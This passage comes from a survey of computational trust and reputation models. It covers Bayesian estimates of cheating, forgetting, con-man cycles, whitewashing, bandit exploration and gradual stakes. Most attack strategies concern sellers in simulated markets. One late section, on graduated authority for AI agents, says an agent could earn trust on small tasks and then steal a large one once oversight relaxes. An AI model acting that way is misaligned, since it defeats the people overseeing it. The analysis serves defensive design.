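ElSalamouny and colleagues prefer that the trustor make its predictions with a hidden Markov model rather than adjust the beta formula. Suppose a seller is either running normally, when it fails on 5% of orders, or in trouble, when it fails on 95%. After each order, a seller running normally has a 1% chance of getting into trouble, and a seller in trouble has a 10% chance of recovering. The buyer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the seller is in trouble, then adjusts it for the chance that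 the seller's state changes before the next order.

| Events after a long run of deliveries | d, hidden Markov model | d, beta formula with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| One defection | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Two defections | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Three defections | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| One defection, then one delivery | 0.07 | 0.16 |

One defection changes both methods' estimates by about the same amount. After a second, the hidden Markov model treats the defections as a sign that the seller has changed, while the forgetting formula still averages them with old deliveries. If the seller delivers after the first defection instead, the hidden Markov model treats that defection as an accident.

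This buyer knew the states and the chances of moving between them. A real buyer would have to estimate them, and a seller that gets into trouble once in 100 orders gives it very few examples to learn from. Algorithms for this exist, but they need long records or data pooled from many sellers. The errors in the previous section's table also come from comparing forgetting with a forecaster that can see the seller's current state. A buyer with a hidden Markov model has to infer the state, so it would make errors too, which ElSalamouny and colleagues do not measure.

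Hang, Wang and Singh, in *An Adaptive Probabilistic Trust Model and its Evaluation*, applied forgetting to a trustor's record of the agents that recommend partners to it. The trustor compares each recommendation with its own experience and gives it a score, q, between 0 and 1. If the trustor's own record of a seller is (9, 1), a recommendation that puts the seller's reliability at 0.9 scores 1, while an estimate of 0.8 scores 0.69 and an estimate of 0.5 scores 0.03. The trustor multiplies its old counts for the recommender by 1 − β, then adds q to the positive count and 1 − q to the negative one. It gives both additions less weight if the recommendation was uncertain. The discount rate β is 1 minus the forgetting factor λ, so a β of 0.4 corresponds to a λ of 0.6.

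In a simulation of 20 rounds, half of the recommenders were honest for ten rounds and then started to lie. With β at 0, the trustor's estimate of their reliability fell slowly to 0.5 by the end, because half of the evidence came from the honest rounds. With β at 0.4, the estimate fell faster and ended well below 0.5. With β at 0.8, it fell faster still, but the trustor's certainty stayed low throughout because it had discarded most of its evidence.

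Hang and colleagues also tested a service provider that alternated between perfect and worthless service every two rounds. Their model estimated its reliability at 0.51 on average, close to the true average of 0.48, while a version based on Jøsang's formulas estimated it at 0.76. But a client that relied on the average would have predicted each round no better than by tossing a coin, even though every round was predictable from the pattern.

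### Fixed types and incentives

Drift is still a statistical problem, because the seller's changes don't depend on what the buyer believes. Hazard and Singh (2009), in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, use a distinction from Chrysanthos Dellarocas to separate such cases from strategic ones. Under adverse selection, partners differ in ways they can hardly change, such as the connection speed of a computer on a file-sharing network. The trustor has to find out what each partner is like, and statistics is the right tool. Under moral hazard, a partner could behave well but would have to give something up to do so, as when a seller can save money by shipping inferior goods. The trustor has to ask what the partner gains by cheating, which is a question for game theory. Hazard and Singh add that most real applications mix the two.

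A seller that responds to incentives can have a spotless record and still be about to cheat. Suppose a seller has delivered 20 orders at $10 each, and the buyer is now considering a $500 order. With a uniform prior, the buyer's estimate of d is 1/22, or 4.5%. If the goods are worth $550 to the buyer, the buyer would gain $50 or lose $500, so it should order if d is below 9.1%. The buyer orders, and the seller keeps the money without delivering. The record is now (20, 1) and the estimate of d is 8.7%, which is still below 9.1%, so a buyer that followed the formula would send the same seller another $500.

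The arithmetic is correct, but the 20 deliveries are not evidence about the $500 order, because an honest seller and a seller waiting for a larger prize would both have made them. Suppose that 80% of sellers always deliver, 10% cheat at random on half of their orders, and 10% deliver every small order and steal the first large one. After 20 deliveries, the seller is almost certainly not a random cheat, and the chance that it is waiting to steal a large order is 0.1/0.9, or 11%, up from 10%. A buyer who allowed for this type of seller would refuse the $500 order.

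Whether a seller gains by cheating depends on the size of the current order and the amount of business still to come, and neither is in r or s. If a quarter of the price of each order is profit, a seller who cheats on a $10 order takes $10 instead of $2.50, and the extra $7.50 equals the profit on three more $10 orders. If a cheated buyer never returns, cheating on that order pays only when the seller expects fewer than three further orders. On the $500 order, the extra $375 equals the profit on 150 of the $10 orders.

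### Cheating in cycles

A seller who cheats once can stay and cheat again. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, analysed a "con-man" that cooperates until the victim's trust reaches some level T, defects once, then rebuilds the trust before defecting again. Under the beta formula, each defection raises s by 1, and the con-man needs T/(1 − T) further cooperations to bring trust back to T. That is four cooperations when T is 0.8, nine when it is 0.9 and 19 when it is 0.95. The number stays the same however many times the con-man has cheated before, and the con-man can calculate it without knowing the victim's settings.

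This is less alarming if every order has the same value. A con-man that keeps its trust value at 0.9 cheats on one order in ten, and the buyer's d of 0.1 matches that rate. The damage comes from the seller choosing which order to cheat on. In Salehi-Abari and White's *DART*, the con-man saves its defection for a high-risk interaction. If every cycle consists of one $500 theft and nine $10 deliveries, d still returns to 0.1 before each theft, but the buyer loses most of its money.

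Forgetting can let a con-man regain trust with fewer cooperations. FIRE, a trust model that uses no prior, discounts old ratings by their age. Salehi-Abari and White calculated that a con-man in FIRE needs eight cooperations to get back to a trust of 0.8 with the slowest forgetting they tried, and five with the fastest. Trust in FIRE runs from −1 to 1, so 0.8 corresponds to a d of 0.1. With a uniform prior, forgetting can instead increase the number of cooperations needed. If λ is 0.9, the con-man needs 17 deliveries to get back to a d of 0.1, compared with nine without forgetting, because the prior's imaginary defection never fades and already accounts for most of that d.

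In Salehi-Abari and White's own model, AER, every defection permanently raises the penalty for the next one and lowers the reward for each cooperation. Regaining trust therefore takes longer in each cycle, without any upper limit. They proved that no fixed cycle can exploit the model forever. But an honest seller whose courier occasionally loses a parcel would also find it harder to regain trust each time.

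### Attacks on trust models in a simulated market

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested how profitable planned cheating is. Designers had usually tested their trust models against agents that cheat at random. Kerr and Cohen built a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. Of the sellers, 250 were honest, 250 cheated at random on half of their sales, and 250 followed a plan. Buyers paid in advance and learned after 14 days whether they had been cheated. They always told each other the truth, which made the test easier for the trust models.

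The planned attacks were:

- Value imbalance: the seller delivers small orders and cheats on large ones, while keeping its share of honest sales above a minimum.
- Reputation lag: the seller is honest for 45 days, cheats on every sale for 15 days while the bad news is still on its way, and then opens a new account.
- Re-entry: the seller cheats from the start, drops the account and opens another.
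- Proliferation: the seller offers the same goods through many accounts, so that buyers are more likely to pick one of them. It need not cheat anyone.

They tested these against five trust models. Tran and Cohen's model uses only the buyer's own experience, while the beta system, TRAVOS and a model by Yu and Singh also use other buyers' reports. In Basic Trunits, the market operator lets a seller make a sale only if it can put up enough "trust units" as a deposit. The seller earns more units through honest sales and loses its deposit if it cheats.

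The table shows a cheating seller's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run. A figure above 100 means that cheating sellers earned more than honest ones.

| Attack | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Value imbalance | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
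| Reputation lag | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
| Re-entry | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Proliferation | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |

Four of the five models made random cheating less profitable than honesty, but every model failed against at least two of the planned attacks. The cheats did not need to know which model the buyers used. Cheats who used separate accounts to run several attacks at once, excluding proliferation, earned about 3 to 68 times as much as honest sellers.

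The model that uses only direct evidence did worst against re-entry, and even random cheating was profitable against it. Sellers came and went in this market, and buyers rarely dealt with the same one many times, so a buyer usually had little experience of any one seller. Reliance on direct experience also partly explains why TRAVOS did poorly on value imbalance. Once a TRAVOS buyer has enough experience of a seller, it stops asking others, so it misses their warnings when the seller starts to cheat.

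The exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern. They come from one example run for each case, although Kerr and Cohen report that results varied little between runs, and from a market where two thirds of the sellers were dishonest in some way. But Kerr and Cohen did not tune the attackers' settings, so a more careful cheat might have earned more.

### Coming back under a new name

Re-entry works because a buyer has to assign some d to a stranger. With a uniform prior, that d is 0.5, so a seller gains by changing its name as soon as its defections outnumber its deliveries. With the more generous Beta(9, 1) prior, a stranger starts at 0.1, and a new name benefits any seller whose d is above that. A prior that treats honest newcomers fairly therefore also makes a fresh start more attractive to a cheat. Researchers call this the change of identities problem, or whitewashing (Such,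 2013, *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*).

Friedman and Resnick showed that distrust of newcomers is hard to avoid where new names are free. Newcomers, even honest ones, are treated worse until they have built a record. Charging a fee to open an account, or limiting each person to one account, would let buyers treat newcomers better. In Kerr and Cohen's market, Basic Trunits failed against sellers who re-entered under new names because it gave every new seller some initial trust units.

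### Cheating near the end

A seller that is about to leave the market has no future business to protect. By the earlier calculation, it does better by cheating on a $10 order once it expects fewer than three more orders, and a buyer then can't judge the risk from its good record.

Camerer and Weigelt (1988) created such an ending in the laboratory, in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*. One borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender could see what the borrower had done before. About a third of the borrowers earned more by repaying and the rest by defaulting, but the lenders did not know which sort they faced. In one version, a lender received 10 units for refusing a loan and 40 for a loan that was repaid, and lost 100 if the borrower defaulted. Compared with refusing, a loan could therefore gain 30 or lose 110, so it was worth making if d was below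 30/140, or 0.21.

Borrowers who stood to gain from defaulting mostly repaid in the early rounds, because a default would have put off later lenders. They defaulted more often as the end approached, and lenders became less willing to lend. The beta formula, however, gives a lower risk of default after each repaid loan. After seven repaid loans it gives a d of 1/9, or 0.11, which is low enough to justify the eighth loan. If every borrower who gained from defaulting had waited for the last round, the true risk in that round would have been two in three.

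The lenders had an advantage over most buyers because they knew which round was the last. Sellers rarely tell buyers when they are about to close their accounts. A buyer can watch for signs, such as a sudden rush of large offers, but the record of outcomes doesn't include them.

### Taking the value of an order into account

Jøsang and Ismail suggested weighting outcomes by value, but this does not predict the $500 theft. If every $10 counts as one outcome, d is still 4.5% before the theft and jumps to 71% only afterwards. The higher estimate protects the buyer from a seller that wants to keep cheating under one name, but not from one that plans to leave after the theft.

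Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because it links the size of the next sale to what the seller has already earned. A seller with $200 of honest sales may not have the deposit for a $500 sale. A single buyer can get similar protection by capping order size so that the seller would lose more in future business than it could gain by cheating. In the example, a seller that expected 30 more orders at $10 would lose $75 in profit by cheating, and the cap would be $100, since cheating on a $100 order brings in an extra $75. But the buyer has to guess how many more orders the seller expects, and the cap should fall as the relationship nears its end.

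The buyer could also follow Ramchurn and colleagues' rule and count only past contracts of similar value. It then has no relevant record for the $500 order, so d returns to its prior value of 0.5. This reflects how little the buyer can learn from the small orders, but a buyer that applied the rule strictly would never place its first large order.

### Choosing parameters against the worst attack

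A designer can set λ by assuming that a cheat will study the trust model and choose the best attack against it. Staab and Engel, in *Tuning Evidence-Based Trust Models*, treat this as a game in which the trustor moves first by fixing its parameters. For each setting, a search program looks for the attack that earns the attacker the most. The trustor then picks the setting that leaves it best off against the attack found for that setting.

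They tried this on a network in which a central computer sends batches of calculations to volunteers' machines, some of which return false results to save effort. Each batch of 100 tasks also contains at least five hidden tests with known answers, and more if the machine is less trusted. If the beta formula puts a batch's error rate above 10%, the central computer rejects the whole batch and the machine earns nothing.

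The search covered six families of attack, including constant, random and wave-like error rates. The most successful attack was to behave honestly for a number of rounds and then return one bad batch, which was the most profitable choice in 43% of cases. Against these attacks, the best setting multiplied old evidence by 0.6 at each new batch. Staab and Engel's "ageing factor" is the weight of the new evidence, 0.4, so the forgetting factor is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

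The gain from tuning was small. The trustor earned 83.0 per round with the best setting, compared with 80.9 and 81.7 for two others that Staab and Engel report. Most of the protection probably came from the hidden tests, which limit what an attacker can get away with in any one batch. The tests also make a new identity nearly worthless, because a machine has to return more than 50% errors before its trust drops below a newcomer's, and it earns nothing for any batch with more than 10% errors. The result holds only for the six kinds of attack in the search and for a network in which 10% of the machines are malicious, so the chosen setting may not be the best one against an attack the designer overlooked.

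### Random checks after trust is established

In Staab and Engel's network, checking a partner with a hidden test generally takes as much work as a real task. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) studied how much checking a trustor can safely give up. In their model, pairs of players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1. Finding out what the partner did reduces a player's payoff by 0.25.

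The model has five strategies. Some players always cooperate and some always defect. Tit-for-tat players check their partner's last move every round and copy it. Trusting cooperators start out like tit-for-tat players, but once the partner's cooperations outnumber its defections by three, they cooperate by default and check only a quarter of the time, at random. If a check reveals a defection, they go back to tit-for-tat. Players using the fifth strategy exploit trusting cooperators by cooperating until they have earned trust and defecting from then on.

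In a game of 50 rounds, trust is established after three. A partner that then starts defecting against a trusting cooperator goes undetected for four rounds on average, earning about 8 in total and nothing afterwards. It would have earned 47 by cooperating for the remaining 47 rounds. With that many rounds left, checking about one round in 29 would be enough to make betrayal unprofitable. With five rounds left, betrayal would be more profitable than cooperating even if the trustor checked a quarter of the time.

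Han and colleagues let strategies spread through a population of 100 players, who tended to copy those with higher earnings. Trusting cooperators were the most common type when a check cost up to about 0.3. Tit-for-tat became rarer as checks got more expensive, because its players paid for one in every round. When the cost was high, most players defected. Frequent checks by trusting cooperators wasted money, while very rare ones let players who waited to be trusted before cheating take over. When checks were cheap but trusting players hardly ever used them, the population cooperated less than it would have without any trust-based strategies.

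The outcome also depended on the stakes and the length of the game. In games of 20 rounds with payoffs a thousand times larger, players that cooperated until trusted and then defected were by far the most common. In longer games, trusting cooperators remained competitive even at high stakes. Han and colleagues made the test harder for trusting players by letting defectors know exactly when their partners would stop checking, but easier by assuming that a check always revealed the truth.

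The model also gives every round in a game the same stakes, which is its biggest difference from the $500 order. Random checks work by stopping a series of small betrayals early. A seller that needs only one betrayal has the money before any check can catch it, so a buyer that relaxes its checks on routine orders still has to limit how much it could lose on large ones.

### Trust between players that learn from data

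So far, only the trustee has been strategic. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) models players who are each both trustor and trustee, and who predict each other with simplified statistical models. Players decide one after another whether to cooperate, and each sees only what the previous player did. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, and the player gains 1 if the next player cooperates.

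Cooperation can last when players have accurate beliefs. Suppose the cost is 0.5, and players cooperate with probability 1 after a cooperation and 0.5 after a defection. Cooperating raises a player's chance of receiving the benefit by 0.5, which exactly covers the cost. Players therefore have no reason to depart from this pattern, and in the long run everyone cooperates.

Spiegler's players get their beliefs from a method that penalises complexity, as many machine-learning methods do. It sorts situations into groups and predicts the average behaviour in each group. More groups give a closer fit, but each one adds a fixed penalty, c. If nearly everyone cooperates, defections are so rare that a separate group for situations that follow a defection hardly improves the fit. Once the method merges those situations with others, players no longer see that defection has consequences, and they stop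 cooperating.

With a single cost, θ, the size of this effect follows from a short calculation. If P is the share of players who cooperate, keeping the two situations apart reduces the average squared error by

P × (1 − P) × θ²

The method keeps them apart only if this is at least c. Since P × (1 − P) is at most 1/4, cooperation is impossible if c is greater than θ²/4. With a penalty (c) of 0.04 and a cost (θ) of 0.5, cooperation can't exceed 80%. At a cost of 0.4 the limit is 50%, and at 0.2 nobody cooperates. Cooperation is harder to sustain when its cost is low, because a small difference in behaviour is then enough to support it, and the method ignores small differences.

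Cooperation is harder to sustain when the cost can take many values, because the method has to make more distinctions and each one adds to the penalty. Spiegler proves that, apart from special combinations of costs, cooperation cannot occur at m different cost levels if 2cm³ is greater than 1. When c is 0.04, this limits cooperation to at most two levels, however many there are in total. As the number of levels grows, the overall rate of cooperation falls towards zero.

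Trust therefore survives only partially in this model. The result depends on a penalty that stays fixed however much data the players have. In practice, a learning method can draw more distinctions as its data grows, and Spiegler describes the penalty as a stand-in for the limits of finite samples. Data is scarcest on the punishments that sustain cooperation, because a threat that works is rarely carried out. A buyer that keeps one pair of counts per seller uses the simplest fit. It puts every order in a single group, whatever the order's size and whatever the buyer itself did last time, so it cannot learn that a seller's good conduct depends on either.

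## Learning only about partners one has trusted

A buyer gets direct evidence about a seller only by ordering from it. If the buyer trusts a bad seller, further orders will reveal the mistake, at a cost, but if it refuses to order from a good one, it gets no new direct evidence and its mistaken estimate does not change.

Some buyers never place a first order. A buyer that could lose nine times what it could gain should order only if the cheating probability, d, is below 0.10, but a uniform prior gives every stranger an estimated d of 0.5. The buyer therefore refuses every stranger, and every record stays at (0, 0), even in a market where nobody cheats.

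### Dropping a seller after a bad start

If the buyer's possible gain and loss on each order are instead equal, it orders unless d is above 0.5. With a uniform prior, d first exceeds 0.5 when defections outnumber deliveries by one, and the buyer then never orders from that seller again.

The seller's lead, r − s, starts at 0. Each order raises it by 1 with probability p, the seller's true rate of delivery, or lowers it by 1 with probability q = 1 − p. Mathematicians call this a random walk. The buyer drops the seller when the lead reaches −1. Let h be the probability that this ever happens. It happens at once if the first order fails. If the first order arrives, the lead has to fall by two steps, and the chance of each fall is again h. Therefore

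h = q + p × h²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and q/p. The chance of dropping the seller within a given number of orders starts at 0 and rises with that number, but never exceeds the smaller solution. So h is the smaller solution, which is q/p if the seller delivers more than half of its orders and 1 otherwise. A seller that delivers 80% of the time has a 0.2/0.8, or 25%, chance of losing the buyer for good.

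For a seller that delivers 40% of the time, h is 1. Let N be the average number of orders before the buyer drops the seller. The buyer always places the first order, and if it arrives, the lead has to fall by two steps, which takes 2N further orders on average. This gives N = 1 + 0.4 × 2N, so N is 5. When the buyer drops the seller, defections outnumber deliveries by one, so on average three of the five orders fail.

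| Seller's true rate of delivery | Chance that the buyer drops it | Average orders before a drop, if one happens |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.1 |
| 80% | 25% | 1.7 |
| 60% | 67% | 5 |
| 40% | 100% | 5 |
| 20% | 100% | 1.7 |

When the buyer drops an 80% seller, it usually does so on the first order. It cannot tell these sellers from the 20% sellers afterwards, because both groups leave exactly the same mix of records. Its final estimate of d for the dropped 80% sellers averages 0.65, while the true value is 0.2. The average across all 80% sellers is 0.31, because the estimates for those it keeps settle at the true value.

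A more patient buyer makes fewer of these mistakes but loses more orders to bad sellers. If the buyer waits until defections outnumber fulfilled orders by two before dropping a seller, it drops only 6% of the 80% sellers, but places ten orders with each 40% seller and loses six of them. A buyer that starts from Beta(9, 1) waits until defections lead by nine. It almost never drops an 80% seller but loses 27 orders to each 40% seller.

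### Why bad impressions last longer

Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, applies the same reasoning to impressions of other people. People usually seek out those they like, so a bad experience makes another meeting less likely. Negative first impressions are therefore less likely to change than positive ones, even if everyone draws sensible conclusions from what they see.

People who meet regardless of what they think of each other have more chances to change their minds. According to Denrell, this could explain why people judge those near them more favourably and are biased against members of other groups. Similarly, a buyer that can get a part from only one seller has to keep ordering after a bad start, and will eventually find out how reliable the seller is.

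The beta formula is still right on average when experience is selective. If sellers' cheating rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, those that cheated on their first order would cheat on two thirds of later orders on average, as the formula predicts. But a quarter of them would cheat on less than half, and the buyer would have been better off keeping those. The buyer also underestimates how often some of the worst sellers cheat, but this does no harm because it has stopped ordering from them.

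### Experiments on selective feedback

*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested whether this kind of feedback makes people too suspicious of strangers. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. The main figures, given in *The Trust Gap*, a summary by the psychologist Jeremy Dean, include 120 participants and 56 videos. A participant could keep €7.50 or hand it over, in which case it grew to €30 and the other person could share it equally or keep it all. Trusting someone could gain or lose €7.50, so it paid on average if more than half of the people in the videos would share.

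In fact 80% would share, but participants expected only 52% to do so. Paying participants for accurate estimates did not remove the error. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, in *Trust as a personal resource*, describe the three conditions:

- One group never learned what the people in the videos had decided.
- A second group learned a person's decision only after trusting that person.
- A third group learned every decision, whether or not they had trusted the person.

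Afterwards, the third group raised its estimate to 71%. Its members handed over the money 70% of the time and became more trusting as the experiment went on. The other two groups did not notice that they had been too sceptical. Fetchenhauer and colleagues write that the bias "vanished" with full feedback, but 71% is still well below 80%, and the original paper reports only that cynicism fell.

Selective feedback can't be the whole explanation. Every video showed a different person, so the participants were learning about strangers in general. Someone in the second group who trusted 28 people at random would have seen about 22 of them share, and the beta formula would then give a d of 0.23. To still believe that only 52% of people would share, this participant would have to think that only about a quarter of the people they turned down would have shared. Participants may have thought they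 saw so much sharing because they were good at choosing whom to trust.

This pessimism is common in this type of game. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that about 75% of people across many studies honour trust, and that others underestimate this share by 20% to 30%. Groups of senior managers at an international bank underestimated the share in all 51 seminars where the researchers ran the game. But the size of the error depends on the game. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game, most second players took the larger payment for themselves, so a low estimate would have been correct.

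### Returning to partners with poor records

Choosing between a reliable partner and a less familiar one is an example of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about each one only by playing it. A gambler who always plays the machine that has done best so far may miss a better one.

One solution is to judge each partner by an optimistic bound, the lowest value of d that is still plausible. Suppose a buyer has a regular seller with a record of (80, 20) and has dropped another with a record of (0, 1). Their estimated values of d are 0.21 and 0.67. If the buyer sets each bound so that there is a 5% chance that the true value is lower, the bounds are 0.14 for the regular seller and 0.22 for the dropped one, so the buyer stays with the regular seller. With a 1% chance, the bounds are 0.12 and 0.10, so the buyer orders from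 the dropped seller again. Standard versions of this rule lower the percentage as the total number of orders grows, so the buyer eventually returns to every seller.

Another solution is posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. Before each order, the buyer draws a random value of d from each seller's posterior curve and orders from the seller with the lowest value. The dropped seller gets about one order in 23. The buyer's risk on that order is 0.67 instead of 0.21, so at first this method adds about one defection in every 50 orders. If the seller defects again, its chance of getting the next order falls to about 1%.

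Under either rule, a cheat that steals at every opportunity under the same name gets few orders. If it returns under a new name, its chance of winning the draw goes back to 21%. A patient cheat does even better by delivering until it has the best record. It then gets most of the buyer's orders under both rules, including the one it wants to steal.

The standard bandit problem also ignores the cost of a trial. In *Adaptive Budgeted Bandit Algorithms for Trust Development in a Supply-Chain*, Sen, Ridgway and Ripley (2015) give each trial a price and the trustor a fixed budget. The trustor ranks partners by their average reward per unit of cost. One of the paper's methods tries every partner once, keeps the better half, tries those again, and continues until one is left. With eight sellers, this takes 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 orders.

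A partner that this method eliminates can return if those ranked above it start to do badly, but a good seller that failed its only trial stays out for as long as the favourite does well. Sen and colleagues also found that a simpler rule, trying each partner once and then always using the best so far, performed very well on average. The partners in their study differed in how quickly they finished a job. A completion time usually gives more information than a single success or failure, so one trial each may be less reliable for a buyer that sees only whether parts arrive.

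### Counting the value of information

A buyer can also calculate whether a trial is worth its cost. Suppose the buyer gains or loses $10 on each order, has no other seller to turn to, and is considering a second order from a seller that failed the first. With d at 0.67, the expected loss is $3.33. If the second order revealed the seller's true cheating rate, the buyer would have a one-in-four chance of finding that it was below 0.5 and the seller was worth keeping. Knowing the rate would be worth an average of $0.83 on every later order, so the trial would pay for itself after four of them.

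The buyer learns much less than that from a single order, since even a delivery would only bring d back to 0.5. The exact answer comes from working backwards from the last order the buyer expects to place. At each possible record, the buyer compares stopping with placing one more order and choosing optimally afterwards. With a uniform prior, a second chance is worthwhile if the buyer has at least 11 orders left, including this one. A buyer that looks only at d would refuse to give a second chance, however many orders it had left.

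This calculation becomes impractical when there are many partners, each with many possible records, so Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2008) use an approximation in *Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers*. For each choice of partner, the trustor adds the expected reward to the expected value of learning exactly how good that partner is. That information has value only if it changes the decision, either because another partner proves better than the one who seemed best, or because the one who seemed best proves worse than the second best.

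If the buyer in the example counts rewards one order at a time, this method gives a stranger a value of $2.50, so the buyer would try the stranger. The seller that failed once has a value of −$3.33 + $0.83, or −$2.50, so the buyer would refuse it. The approximation overstates the value of a trial by assuming that one trial reveals everything, but counting the benefit for only one order understates it.

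Teacy and colleagues tested the method in a simulated competition between agents that valued paintings. More accurate agents won more clients, and each agent could improve its valuations by buying opinions from others. Forty agents sold opinions without competing. Five gave very accurate opinions, 20 gave mediocre ones and 15 gave poor ones, so finding the best five was a large advantage. The new method earned more than 1.6 times as much as any of the ten other strategies, one of which had won the competition in both previous years. A version that modelled its partners in the same way, but did not consider the value of information, came tenth out of 11.

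The advantage depended on good partners being rare. When accurate and mediocre sellers of opinions were equally common, the method only matched the previous winner. The model also treats each partner's reliability as fixed, so it offers no protection against a seller that behaves well only while the buyer is exploring.

### Starting with small stakes

A trustor that doubts a partner can start with an order it can afford to lose rather than refuse to deal. A smaller order reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so the highest acceptable d stays the same. If a buyer could gain $10 or lose $90, and puts d at 0.5, its expected loss is $40. On an order one hundredth the size, the expected loss is only $0.40, and what the buyer learns about the partner may be worth far more than that.

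In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson (1999) studied a partnership in which neither partner knows the other's intentions. They jointly set the stakes, and either can betray the other at any time. In the most efficient outcomes, the stakes generally start low and rise over time, and honest and dishonest partners reveal themselves quickly. Two honest partners can build up cooperation however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

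How fast the stakes can rise depends on what a cheat gains by waiting. Suppose a cheat has no stock of its own and loses 20% of the price on every order it delivers. The buyer orders once a month, and the cheat values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. If the current order is for $10, the cheat can steal the $10 now, or deliver at a loss of $2 and steal the payment for the next order. If the next order is for $13, waiting is worth 0.9 × $13 − $2, or $9.70, so the cheat steals now. If the next order is for $20, waiting is worth $16, so it delivers. This cheat waits if the stakes rise by more than a third each month.

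Increasing order sizes slowly is expensive when the seller is honest. At 30% a month, it takes 15 increases to get from $10 to $500. If the buyer gains 10% of the price of each delivered order, its first 15 orders bring in $167, compared with $750 if each had been for $500. In return, the buyer loses only $10 instead of $500 to a seller who cheats on the first order. Over those 15 months, starting small does better than placing $500 orders only if more than about 54% of new sellers cheat on the first order.

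A slow start does not expose a seller that profits from honest orders while it waits for a large one to steal. The buyer must also keep to the slow schedule, even though each delivery makes a larger order more tempting, because a cheat that expects the buyer to skip ahead will wait. Watson notes that partners reveal themselves more slowly when the plan must meet a strong requirement that it survive renegotiation.

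Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (*Starting Small*, 2016) tested the idea with pairs of students who played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. Ten tokens were at stake over the two rounds. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, a computer had split the stakes between the rounds at random, and pairs earned most when about a third were in the first round. In the new experiment, both players proposed a split and the computer picked one of the proposals.

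The players moved towards the split that had earned most in the earlier experiment, and it again gave the highest joint earnings. Pairs also earned more with this split when a player had chosen it than when the computer had. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the partner may learn something about a player's intentions from the proposal itself.

When the first round was too small, selfish players lost little by cooperating in it, so their cooperation was poor evidence of what they would do next. The larger second round also made defection more tempting. A $10 order before a $500 order puts only 2% of the total at stake in the first round, far below the share that worked best. The experiment had only two rounds, so it doesn't show how large each step should be in a longer relationship.

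### Limits that loosen as trust grows

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose a similar approach for AI agents that hand tasks to each other or to people. Under "graduated authority", agents that others trust little face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, the system automatically withdraws that agent's permissions.

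A cap allows a doubtful agent to keep working, so its record can recover from a bad start. Oversight also helps, because it can reveal, before any harm is done, how the agent behaved. But capped agents can't take on valuable work, and somebody has to do the checking. Withdrawing all of an agent's permissions would again cut off new evidence about it, unless it could still earn trust on small, supervised tasks.

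Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could build a reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest keeping separate credentials for separate skills, and judging how an agent works as well as what it produces. Separate credentials would stop an agent from using its record in translation to get access to payments, but not from making many small payments honestly before stealing a large one. Under graduated authority, the agent would also face the least oversight when its cap was high enough to make theft worthwhile.

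## When there is too little history

A small first order is useful only if the buyer can later act on what it learned. In large open systems, a buyer often never deals with the same seller again, and it starts with a record of (0, 0) for most sellers it meets.

### How rare repeat dealings are

Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, followed 1,000 sellers on eBay from February to June 1999. The sellers sold 168,680 items to 121,564 different buyers. Of the buyer-seller pairs that traded, 89.0% did so only once, and 1.1% did so more than four times.

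In 17.9% of sales, the buyer and seller had already traded during those five months. But most repeat purchases came within a few days of each other, often because sellers charged less to ship several items together. Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest treating most of these as a single interaction. The figures may understate long relationships, though, because they exclude any trades before February or after June. Even so, the average seller made 169 sales while the average pair traded only 1.2 times, so there was plenty of evidence about most sellers but no single buyer had much of it.

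Records get shorter as a market grows. If the numbers of buyers and sellers both double and each buyer places as many orders as before, there are twice as many orders but four times as many possible buyer-seller pairs, so the average record is half as long. Sreenivas and Cohen, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Stereotypes*, simulated a market in which ten buyers each made 500 purchases from 250 sellers, an average of two from each seller.

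Turnover also shortens records. If 5% of sellers leave each month, the average seller stays for 20 months, and a buyer that orders from it monthly places about 20 orders. If these orders are split equally among four kinds of goods, and the buyer keeps a separate record for each kind, each record has only about five outcomes. Even if the seller delivers all five times, the 95% upper limit on the cheating probability, d, is still 39%. A buyer can build longer records by staying with a few sellers, but it learns nothing about the others.

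### What a short record costs

Teacy and colleagues used a simulation of their TRAVOS model to measure the error that short records cause. The simulation had 101 service providers, whose probabilities of cooperating ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A trustor estimated each provider's probability after 0 to 20 interactions with it. The error was the average distance between the estimates and the true values, so a trustor that always guessed 0.5 would have an error of 0.25.

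The expected error of a trustor that uses only its own record follows from the beta formula. After one interaction, the trustor estimates the probability of cooperation as 2/3 if the provider cooperated and 1/3 if it defected. If providers' true probabilities of cooperation are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this estimate is off by an average of 16/81, or about 0.20. The same calculation gives the following errors for longer records.

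| Interactions with each provider | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.07 |

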